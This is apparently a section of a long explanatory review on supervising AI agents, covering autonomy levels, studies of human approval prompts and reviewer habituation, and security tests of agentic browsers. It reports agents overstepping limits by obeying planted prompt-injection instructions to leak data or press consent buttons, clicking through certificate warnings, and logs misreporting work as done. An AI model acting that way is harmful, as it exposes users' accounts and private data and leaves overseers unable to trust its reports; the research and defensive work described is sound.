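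Some losses can't be measured in hours, such as losing the only copy of the family's photos. Treating L as infinite would make the agent ask before any action that might affect them, but with the invented numbers above, she would still approve an unwanted deletion about once in 1,250 such requests. Asking isn't enough protection for something irreplaceable, so before the agent starts work, she should make a second copy that it can't reach. The rule also adds the owner's time to other people's losses, even though her relatives gain nothing from the seconds she saves by not being asked.

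### The argument against fully autonomous agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sorts systems into five levels by how much the model controls, and argues against building systems at the highest. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a programmer has written. At the third it selects a tool and its inputs, and at the fourth it controls how many steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth level, full autonomy, it writes and runs new code.

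Mitchell and colleagues collected descriptions of agents from products, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and examined how more autonomy would affect 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. Some benefits grow with autonomy, such as efficiency, because the user has less to do. But language models make mistakes and behave inconsistently, and over many steps the mistakes compound. At the first four levels of autonomy, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can block communication with outsiders, for example. An agent that writes its own code might get around such limits in ways nobody foresaw. They find no clear benefit that requires full autonomy, and conclude that people should always keep some control.

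Their closing example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were coming. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the warning with other systems and found the error. The example supports human control, but the people involved could check independent instruments. An owner who sees only the agent's own account of a volume can't do that, so her oversight is less useful.

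The argument is based on an analysis of values and likely effects, without a measured comparison of harm at each level. It also depends on what "fully autonomous" means. In their table, any model that creates and runs new code qualifies, which would include a coding agent that writes and runs a clean-up script. In the text, they add that the code must go "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude the same agent in a secure sandbox. Feng and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that its user can only watch or switch off. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, also oppose full autonomy, but by that they mean a system that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) says that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, which can be true only under the stricter definitions.

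Some writers defend full autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues report the arguments that it could help scientists understand human intelligence, that it could offset human error, and that artificial general intelligence, which could help with problems such as hunger, would have to be fully autonomous. They reply that even a general intelligence should remain under some human control. Feng and colleagues think the risks outweigh the benefits in most cases but see two possible exceptions. One is work so complex that a person's intervention makes the result worse. The other is a closed environment, such as a simulation, where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world. On the home server, a disposable copy of the album program with no real photos would come close to such an environment.

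*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that oversight can undermine the main reason for using an agent, its ability to work alone, and that people struggle to supervise agents that act at superhuman speed. It also warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may fail, and that some actions may be impossible to reverse. These risks strengthen the case for stopping an agent before an irreversible action, even if the problems with oversight weaken the case for watching every step.

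Another reply is that tighter limits needn't make an agent less useful. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) describes a business system in which the model can request only actions that developers have defined in advance, and other software checks and carries them out. It reports that these limits made a deployed system both safer and more useful. A homelab owner may have only an evening to define such actions, much less time than a company has. She could still start with one, the script that deletes old album exports, and let the agent run it without asking.

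## Experiments on people supervising agents

An approval prompt protects the home server only if the owner refuses unwanted actions. Several experiments published in 2026 gave volunteers an agent to supervise and counted the bad actions or wrong results they accepted. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of giving permission, with participants from outside the software industry.

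### Three ways to supervise the same day

The 113 participants each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of email, calendar tasks and a trip to the airport. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride, were necessary for its tasks. The other seven, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, were overreach that nobody had asked for. When a prompt appeared, it described the action in plain language and gave the data, recipient or amount involved.

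Thirty-four people had to allow or deny every action. For another 44, a model reviewed the actions first. It let 8 necessary actions run and sent the other 10, including all the overreach, to the participant. The remaining 35 wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. In this group, five harmless actions that did not fit any of the four kinds, such as looking up the travel time, ran automatically.

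| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% (97 of 245) |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

Participants who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. In Yan's adjusted estimate, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated review group, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants completed 94.1% of the necessary actions when they approved each one and 96.9% with automated review, and completion was also high under the rules. The rules saved about seven prompts per person compared with approving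 every action, but writing them took time, so the total time wasn't reliably shorter.

None of the groups did especially well. Even the people who were asked to approve every action let about four in ten overreach actions through, so their refusal rate was close to the hypothetical 60% used earlier to illustrate the rule for asking. With automated review, the model flagged all seven overreach actions, so every failure was a person's decision. Participants approved 142 of the 308 prompts about those actions.

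### Why the standing rules let more through

Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision for later. Those rules produced 199 prompts about overreach, and people approved 133 of them. Another 15 overreach actions ran automatically under "allow" rules, while "never" rules blocked 31. So people had explicitly approved nine in ten of the overreach actions that ran in this group.

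"Ask" was a sensible choice where a category mixed wanted and unwanted actions. A "never" rule for spending, for example, would have blocked the airport ride. Every private-data action that day was overreach, so a "never" rule for private data would have blocked nothing people wanted, but 23 of 35 people still chose "ask". They had to choose without knowing which actions would come up.

This explains why the decisions came back to people, but not why they then approved two-thirds of the prompts, when people who had to review every action allowed only 40%. Selection may account for some of the gap, since anyone who chose "never" saw no prompts in that category, so the prompts went to more permissive people. But selection can't explain the lower blocking overall, because that figure includes everything the "never" rules stopped. The number of prompts can't explain it either, since this group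 saw fewer than the people who reviewed every action. Perhaps people who had written rules assumed that the rules had already dealt with anything dangerous, but Yan's design can't test that.

Before the simulated day, participants judged eight examples of things an assistant might do. Yan matched 56 of the later overreach prompts to examples that the same person had answered with "never". People still approved 24 of the 56, perhaps because they had good reasons in the particular case or because the request looked reasonable when it arrived.

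The table shows how many people approved each overreach action when a prompt asked them about it.

| Overreach action | Approval of every action | Automated review | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 (88%) | 37 of 44 (84%) | 31 of 31 (100%) |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35%) | 22 of 44 (50%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 of 34 (35%) | 16 of 44 (36%) | 17 of 29 (59%) |
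| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 (35%) | 18 of 44 (41%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 7 of 34 (21%) | 13 of 44 (30%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32%) | 17 of 44 (39%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 (35%) | 19 of 44 (43%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |

Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned task didn't call for it, whether or not the user would object. Almost everyone allowed the assistant to call the airport. Excluding that call, the approval rates are 32%, 40% and 61%, and the groups rank in the same order. The timesheet is the closest case to the old phone backups on the home server, because it involved a prompt to permanently delete something nobody had mentioned. At least a third of each group allowed the deletion.

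An "ask" rule for deleting Docker volumes would therefore protect the owner of the home server less than it seems to. A "never" rule for the agent doesn't depend on her attention, and she can still delete volumes herself on the rare occasions when that's necessary. Yan suggests showing people examples of the actions they would have to decide on under an "ask" rule before they choose it. Yan also suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one recipient and asking about new ones.

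Software also has to identify which rule applies. Yan built a program that used a model to sort tools into categories by their names and descriptions, and tested it separately from the main experiment. A simulated "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of the tools it should have allowed. A server that refuses deletions from the agent's account doesn't need to interpret tool descriptions.

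### Limits of Yan's experiment

Participants had no real money or files at stake, and the session took about 11 minutes. People might be more careful with their own bank records, or less careful after a month of prompts. The three arrangements differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of writing rules. The automated reviewer made one fixed decision per action before the study began, so the results don't measure how often such a reviewer would miss overreach in live use.

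Yan was the only author and had no access to an ethics board, so the study had no formal ethics review. Participants gave informed consent, and the simulation involved no real accounts. Yan registered the outcomes and exclusion criteria before collecting the main data, which made it harder to choose a favorable analysis afterwards.

Recruitment is a more serious concern for the comparison, because later recruits might have differed from earlier ones. Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more and put them all in the rules group because it had ended up smaller. In the initial randomized sample of 94 people, the rules group blocked 25.0 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 9.8 to 40.2) and 19.0 points less than those with automated review (4.4 to 33.5). The later recruits therefore didn't create the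 result, though only 16 people in that initial sample had written rules.

### What people see of the agent's work

Yan's participants judged one clearly described action at a time. After a long job, the owner may have dozens of steps to check, and only one may contain the error. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this kind of checking, using Magentic-UI, an agent that can use a browser, run code and handle files. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

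In the first study, participants could see the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and a live view of the browser. They could also edit the plan or take over the browser. They ran three tasks at once: putting a pizza in an online cart, listing a website's tuna appetizers, and working out how much annual aquarium passes would save a family. The person and the agent together got the pizza wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts, the appetizers in 5 of 10 and the aquarium in 10 of 12. In six aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the correct answer.

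In the one failed pizza order, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items as added, but the cart held only two. Another participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. Participants also complained that the log was long and repetitive, which made it hard to return to after doing something else.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried three shorter displays of finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written answer with links to the supporting screenshots, and a specification listing the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked answer and 65% with the specification. People also took longest with the specification, at almost nine minutes per task. The comparison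 is rough because each display was used for different tasks. People who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still copy the wrong price.

For the last study, the researchers linked the specification to the full record, so that clicking a requirement opened the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this redesign and four with the original display, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. Accuracy was 77.1% with the redesign and 72.9% with the original. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, so the small gain came entirely from accepting more correct answers.

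People who found an error took 230 seconds on average with the redesign, compared with 271 seconds before, but the study had so few participants that the confidence interval includes no difference. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher with the redesign, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 before. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that green check marks may have contributed. The display marked a requirement as met whenever the agent had recorded it as met, even if that was false.

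### Showing the effect of an action

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an approval prompt that draws on a separate record of what the agent did, which is a better source than the agent's own account. In the paper's main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and several steps later the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request itself reveals the problem.

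In one experiment, 80 volunteers each decided whether to approve six harmless and six harmful requests. Each person saw one of four types of prompt, with 20 people assigned to each type. The first briefly described the action. The second added the exact details of the tool call. The third was a log that also included the user's original instruction and everything the agent had done, in order. The fourth contained the same facts as the log, but connected the relevant steps in a statement of what the action would do.

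| Prompt | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instruction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with the effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the effect as well lowered harmful approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this benefit is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. It made no difference when the danger depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either version. People also took about twice as long with the better prompts as with the shortest one, and found them more work.

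On the home server, a prompt of this kind could warn the owner that an "unused" volume still holds the album captions, but prompts rarely include such warnings. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files. The paper also notes that approving a routine-looking setup script authorizes whatever code the script contains.

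The statements in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were always true. In a separate test on 120 harmful requests, their monitoring software detected 107, missed 7 and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other 6. Hossain and colleagues haven't yet tested whether people notice a wrong or incomplete statement. The redesign of Magentic-UI gives some reason to worry that people wouldn't.

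### Checking without finding the fault

More effort may not help if it goes into the wrong check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills supervise a coding agent on six short tasks. In two of the tasks, the researchers had planted a fault that the supplied tests didn't detect. Participants knew the tests covered only basic functions.

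People fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults for which the researchers had a result. In 65 cases they did at least one check beyond the required tests, so laziness wasn't the main reason for the failures. In 23 cases the extra checks were generic, such as asking the agent to look over its own work. In 35 cases people produced evidence that could have revealed the fault, but in 5 of those they misread it, and in 4 others they recognised the fault but didn't manage to fix it.

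One task was to add up a member's charges, and the planted fault made the program ignore refunds. Running the supplied example again couldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund could, because the balance should then be zero. Similarly, the owner of the home server might open the album program after an update, see her photos and conclude that everything worked. To discover that the update had lost the captions, she would have to look for one she remembered.

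Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People also judged their own success poorly. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix a fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Yan's participants likewise felt in control under all three arrangements, even though far more overreach was blocked under some than under others.

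### What repetition does to attention

The owner would need to know how much repeated prompts lower her chance of refusing an unwanted action to apply the rule for asking, and experiments don't yet give a reliable number. Participants had plenty of reason to stay alert, because seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach and half of Hossain and colleagues' requests were harmful. In daily use, an owner might see hundreds of acceptable requests before a bad one. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation, the weakening of a response after repeated exposure, to become the main danger then, and they call for studies that vary how often bad requests occur.

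Dissanayake and colleagues found one hint that attention can fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Still, a single success could plausibly be enough to restore trust.

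*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence over a longer period. It followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests over about seven months. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

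Yu and colleagues favor habituation as the explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality. Better code would have given reviewers good reason to approve more and comment less. The researchers point out that approval rose with a reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the calendar date, which counts against a general improvement in the agents. But experienced reviewers may also have learned to give agents better-defined tasks. The rise was statistically clear for only one of the four agents they examined separately, GitHub Copilot. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), which also looked for habituation in reviews of AI-written code, found a change in reviewers' behavior but not the expected decline in the language of their comments.

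Reviewing code also differs from approving an agent's actions. A reviewer looks at finished changes, whereas a command can affect the machine without leaving a trace in the code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), which surveyed developers about both practices, notes that little is known about whether people who review an agent's code carefully are equally careful about its requests to act. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. A homelab owner who approves ten deletions late at night, for example, may just be tired. The paper warns against software that treats many clicks on "allow" as a wish to stop being asked.

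*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues for sending people fewer requests. Its conclusions come from modelling a reviewer who gets tired, not from watching people, so it doesn't establish how many requests are too many.

### How to test whether approval is real

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging human approval by how reviewers behave. Under its draft scheme, a bank can't claim that people approve every important action just because its software displays a prompt. If the log shows that reviewers approve requests reflexively, the bank must classify the agent as one that works on its own and turns to a person only when it needs help. The suggested evidence includes how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject requests, and how many errors planted as a test they catch.

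Approval time is the easiest measure to record. Yan's participants averaged about 8 seconds per action when they had to approve everything, and the action descriptions were short and plain. Someone who approves a long shell command in one second almost certainly hasn't worked out what it does. Variation in approval time is also useful, because an owner who spends two seconds on both a request to list a folder and a request to delete a volume probably isn't reading either.

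A long delay proves much less. In Yu and colleagues' study, the median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, yet reviewers commented less. The requests had probably just waited longer in a queue. Time spent on the work itself is more informative. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Successful checkers also spent a larger share of the time without typing, perhaps because they were reading.

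A refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many requests should have been refused. If 1 action in 500 is unwanted, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.8% of them, so Anthropic's finding that its users accept 93% of prompts doesn't by itself show that they are careless. A reviewer who refuses almost everything will also block most harmful requests. Hossain and colleagues therefore counted approvals of harmful and harmless requests separately. An owner can't do this from her ordinary log because the requests in it aren't labeled as harmful or harmless.

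Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether a person disagrees with the agent less over time, and whether she still asks for more information when the stakes rise. Less disagreement might mean that the agent has improved, but if she also stops asking questions before risky actions, fading attention is the more likely explanation.

Planted errors measure attention more directly, because the tester knows the right answer. Hsu and colleagues propose inserting a clearly wrong but harmless request and intercepting it before it takes effect. On the home server, the harness could occasionally request permission to delete a folder named after last summer's family vacation and count how often the owner refuses. It must never delete the folder, even if she approves. She also mustn't know when the test will come, so a relative or a random timer would have to choose the time.

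Such a test needs many trials. If she refuses 6 of 10 planted requests, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. The requests also have to resemble the mistakes she is likely to face. A request about an obviously valuable photo folder tests whether she reads the prompt, but not whether she would notice that an "unused" volume holds the captions. Learning that she approved a planted request may also make her more careful for a while, as visible failures seem to have done in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, so her score may overstate her attention during a quiet month.

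If the owner approves the planted deletions, trying harder probably won't work for long. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and having a second person look at long runs of approvals, but a homelab usually has only one administrator. Hsu and colleagues note that an agent that runs without human approval but within well-tested limits may be safer than one that depends on an unreliable person to step in. For the owner, that means giving the agent an account that can't delete the photos or the volumes, and limiting approval prompts to the few she will actually read.

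## Security tests of agents in logged-in browsers

On her own server, the owner can give an agent an account that can't delete the photos. Few websites let her restrict an agent this way, so when it uses her everyday browser, the safety of her accounts depends largely on whether a malicious page can reach the other sites where she is logged in. Browsers rely on the same-origin policy, which dates from 1995, to prevent that. In 2026 several research groups tested how well the policy works when an agent operates the browser.

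### How an agent crosses between websites

An origin is the combination of a page's scheme (http or https), host name and port, a number that distinguishes programs running at the same address. The browser lets a script on one page read data from another only if all three parts match, as Wang, Chen and colleagues explain in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026). If the album program and a backup tool run on the same home server but use different ports, a script on one can't read the other's pages. The same-origin policy also covers frames, which display one website's content inside another's page, so an advertisement in a frame can't read the email around it.

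The same-origin policy doesn't stop an agent from carrying text between sites. Suppose an agent reads the owner's email and later opens a page of release notes where a stranger has planted an instruction. The email is still in the conversation that the harness sends to the model. If the model follows the instruction, the agent can type the email into a comment box on that page. The browser doesn't block this because no script has crossed between the sites.

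### The University of Washington study

To see which agents could do this, Roesner and Kohlbrenner built test pages about an invented user, Alice. Some pages contained frames from a second website. They asked each agent what it could read and had it try to type text. The table shows three of their results, with ChatGPT Atlas in its Agent Mode, which lets it operate pages.

| Browser or extension | Reads a frame from another site | Types into a page when the user asks | Obeyed an instruction on the test page |
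|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas (Agent Mode) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Brave Leo | No | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

To steal data this way, an attacker needs an agent that reads across sites, can write what it has read, and obeys the planted instruction. Atlas met all three conditions, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner got it to pass a frame's contents to the surrounding page and a page's contents to a frame inside it. The second attack is more worrying because many ordinary pages contain advertisements in frames.

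Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the first two conditions but refused the instruction. The researchers made only a simple attempt, so a more determined attacker might still succeed. Edge's agent could read tabs from different sites without asking but couldn't type into any of them, which made it less useful to both attackers and users.

Some agents also remembered text from one site and used it on another. Near the end of the tests, Comet correctly listed the animals that Alice liked on pages it had visited earlier. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe how this memory could mislead a user even without a planted instruction. If a user visits a fake bank page and months later asks for her bank's phone number, the agent may give her the number from the fake page.

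The researchers gave the browser makers more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked an end-to-end prompt injection attack, although the theft had worked on Atlas with a simple instruction from the researchers. Perplexity also declined, and Anthropic and Firefox did not respond, according to the University of Washington's account. Microsoft helped fund the research with gifts, and its browser was among the more restricted ones, but the test pages are public, so others can repeat the work.

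The paper recommends that users avoid these browsers for now. On their website, Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise only caution, particularly with Claude for Chrome, which could run its own code inside web pages. Makers have changed their products since the tests.

### Leaks and unwanted approvals

Wang and colleagues measured how often agents leaked data between sites. In each run, a user asked the agent to do a task involving private information on one page, then a harmless task on a second page that contained a planted instruction. The researchers used imitation websites and counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the targeted information on the second page. Their results add up to leaks in 99 of 150 runs for Atlas and 92 of 150 for Comet using the model Claude Sonnet 4.6.

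Leaks can also happen without an attacker. The researchers placed a page with private information in a frame on another site, then asked an agent in BrowserOS, an open-source browser, to summarise the whole page and enter the summary in a text box on that site. The agent copied the private information in every run. The researchers saw no leaks when the agent visited the two pages one after the other with no planted instruction. An owner who asks for a summary of "this page" may share more than she meant if the page includes a frame she has forgotten.

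Their remedy, SOPGuard, labels text with the site it came from and asks the user before the agent writes it to a different one. No leak in their tests got past this check, and it slowed the browser by only 2–6%. But this shows only that no text moved between sites without SOPGuard asking first. Legitimate tasks often move text between sites, so a user might have to answer many such questions a day, and the experiments on approval prompts give little reason to expect her to read them all.

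In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits also urges developers to extend the same-origin policy to agents. It demonstrated working attacks but did not name the affected products because their makers had declined coordinated disclosure.

A stranger may want lasting access to an account instead of a single piece of data. Many services let another program request such access, which the account holder approves by pressing a button on a consent screen. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tested whether an agent would press the button when the user had asked only for a summary of a page. In a second scenario, the user asked for some setup work, and the agent could register a web address to receive the account's billing data. Agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 completed the unwanted action in all 73 runs with a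 planted note. None of the 92 runs with a harmless note led to the unwanted action.

Telling Haiku that only the user's task could authorise access didn't help much, since 7 of 10 attacks on the consent screen still succeeded. Hossen then had the server record which approvals the task allowed before the agent started. In all 70 attack runs with this check, the agent still sent the unwanted request, but the server rejected it. The action went through in all 73 runs where the user had asked for it.

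Hossen's simulated service never asked for a password again, and the attack runs reused a few successful notes, so 73 out of 73 doesn't estimate how often attacks work in general. More importantly, a misled agent did no harm when the server enforced the limit. An owner can't add this check herself, because the service has to build it. But in the billing-data scenario, the task didn't specify an address, and the planted note supplied one. If she gives the exact value in her request, she at least has something to compare with what the agent enters.

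### The privacy study of December 2025

Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, made 15 measurements on each of eight agents and compared them with the ordinary browsers they were built on. They found 30 problems, with at least two in every agent. Seven of the 30 are that an agent sends page contents to a model on a company's servers, so the total sounds worse than it is, but other problems could hurt a careful user.

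Six of the eight agents gave no warning on a test page that Google lists as phishing, where an ordinary browser would have shown one. Ukani and colleagues also made a shop page that asked visitors for personal information. Claude Computer Use and Director had learned an invented user's email address, login details and sexual orientation in an earlier conversation, and they gave these to the page even when it showed the price without requiring them. Claude for Chrome gave the page only the user's age and zip code, and only when the page withheld the price.

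After receiving the reports, Perplexity fixed Comet's missing warning, Amazon paid a bounty, and Google gave the report its second-highest priority. OpenAI and the company behind Director dismissed theirs. Anthropic asked for more information, and the team behind the open-source tool Browser Use didn't reply.

A website normally proves its identity with a certificate from a recognised authority, but many home routers issue their own, so browsers display a warning. On a test site with this kind of certificate, Claude for Chrome and Comet refused to continue, Google's Project Mariner asked the user, and an agent in Browser Use clicked through the warning to finish its task. The warning is usually harmless on the owner's own router, but clicking through it elsewhere could let someone intercept a password.

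### How often prompt injection succeeds

Attack success rates mean little without the number of attempts and the defences in place. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* gave the first figures for the company's browser extension in August 2025, from 123 test cases. The software developer Simon Willison called even the lower rate "a catastrophic failure rate". In November, Anthropic reported results against an automated attacker that adapts its methods. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, from 2026, uses stronger attacks that professional testers devised. VentureBeat reported figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, taken from the model's February 2026 system card, the developer's report on its tests.

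| Test | Attempts allowed | Without added defences | With added defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome extension, August 2025 | Not stated | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Opus 4.5 in the extension, November 2025 | 100 per test environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% | – |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.5, stronger attacks, 2026 | Not stated | 17.6% | 16.7% (defences of November 2025) |
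| Opus 5, stronger attacks, 2026 | Not stated | 3.8% | 0% |
| Fable 5, stronger attacks, 2026 | Not stated | – | 0.3% |

In August 2025, the added defences were mainly new instructions to the model and blocks on risky kinds of site. Anthropic ran the tests in a mode that rarely consulted the user. By 2026, the defences were automated review of each action before it runs and software that screens web content for planted instructions.

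The two Opus 4.5 rows show how quickly a good score can go out of date. In November 2025, the new defences cut the attack success rate from 8.0% to 1.4%. Against the stronger attacks of 2026, the best defences from that November cut it only from 17.6% to 16.7%. The grading and settings also changed, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but the defences probably did worse because they recognised older attacks. The current score of zero could go out of date in the same way, and Anthropic calls prompt injection a moving target.

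The number of attempts matters because an attacker can keep changing the text, or leave it on a popular page where many agents will read it. For Opus 4.6, the chance of at least one success rose from about one in six on the first attempt to nearly four in five by the 200th. The November figures instead measure the share of individual attacks that succeeded, so the chance that someone with 100 attempts would succeed at least once was probably higher than 1.4%.

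Models have improved but still differ widely. The July 2026 system card for Opus 5 reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That result would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2% even if the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, which they aren't. On a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to figures reproduced in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026). With a single attempt, the rate for Opus 5 was 0.2%. At that rate, a planted comment read by 10,000 agents would mislead about 20 of them.

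Most of these figures come from a company testing its own product. Wang and colleagues found frequent leaks in Comet with an Anthropic model, but the model was an older one and the test didn't include the defences in Anthropic's extension. An owner therefore can't apply one model's rate to every browser that offers that model. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and the newer results don't rule that out.

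### Limits on sites, actions and logins

Some attacks will probably get through, so it's worth limiting what a misled agent can reach. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) describes Google's approach, in which Chrome is meant to keep two lists for each task, one of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. A separate model that doesn't see web content selects the relevant sites. Malicious instructions on a page of release notes then couldn't send the agent to the owner's email, because the task doesn't involve email.

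Google began with a simpler version that tracked only the sites where the agent may act. This may explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner could still get Chrome's agent to read a frame from another site a few weeks later. The design also can't protect a site that the task requires, such as the owner's mailbox when she asks the agent to answer her mail. The limits can interrupt legitimate tasks too, because the agent stops or asks when it needs a site that Chrome didn't expect. Parker gives no success rates for attacks against Chrome, so it's hard to say how much the limits help.

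Chrome also asks the user to confirm before the agent opens a site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. Before a purchase or a message, the agent "will try to pause", which is a weaker promise because software has to recognise that the step is important. A confirmation interrupts the user and can stop a wrong order, but it doesn't cover what the agent has already read. Shops may also object to agents altogether, whatever the user has confirmed.

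Blocking whole categories of site is simpler. It keeps an agent from following a planted instruction to read a bank balance, but users have to do their banking themselves. Anthropic blocked financial sites in its 2025 pilot. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the extension now asks before opening them and blocks only categories such as adult and pirated content. Anthropic acknowledges on the same page that its lists probably miss some sites. Home routers and webmail are unlikely to be on any such list, and attackers can use webmail to reset other passwords.

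An agent running logged out can't use a person's logged-in sessions. Atlas's Agent Mode, for example, could see Alice's personalised pages only after the researchers switched it to its logged-in state. Without her cookies, a misled agent can't read her mail or approve anything in her name. It can still look up release notes or compare prices, but it can't do any job that needs an account. In Atlas, the logged-in setting persists, so a user who turns it on for one errand has to remember to turn it off. Logging out doesn't protect information Alice has typed into the chat.

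As a compromise, the owner can create a separate browser profile for the agent, with its own cookies, history and saved passwords, and log in only to the sites the agent needs. Anthropic recommends a profile without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts, and Browser Use opens its own profile by default. A misled agent can still misuse the few accounts logged in there, but the profile gives it no access to the others. The owner has to log in twice and resist adding another account each time the agent asks.

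A clean profile also helps protect against malicious browser extensions. Ofonagoro (2026), in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents*, reports that such an extension could manipulate agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. Most of that risk goes away if the agent's profile has no extensions except the agent itself. But this protection works only for agents that stay inside the browser, because an agent with a root shell on the same computer could read the files of every profile.

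### What a watching person can catch

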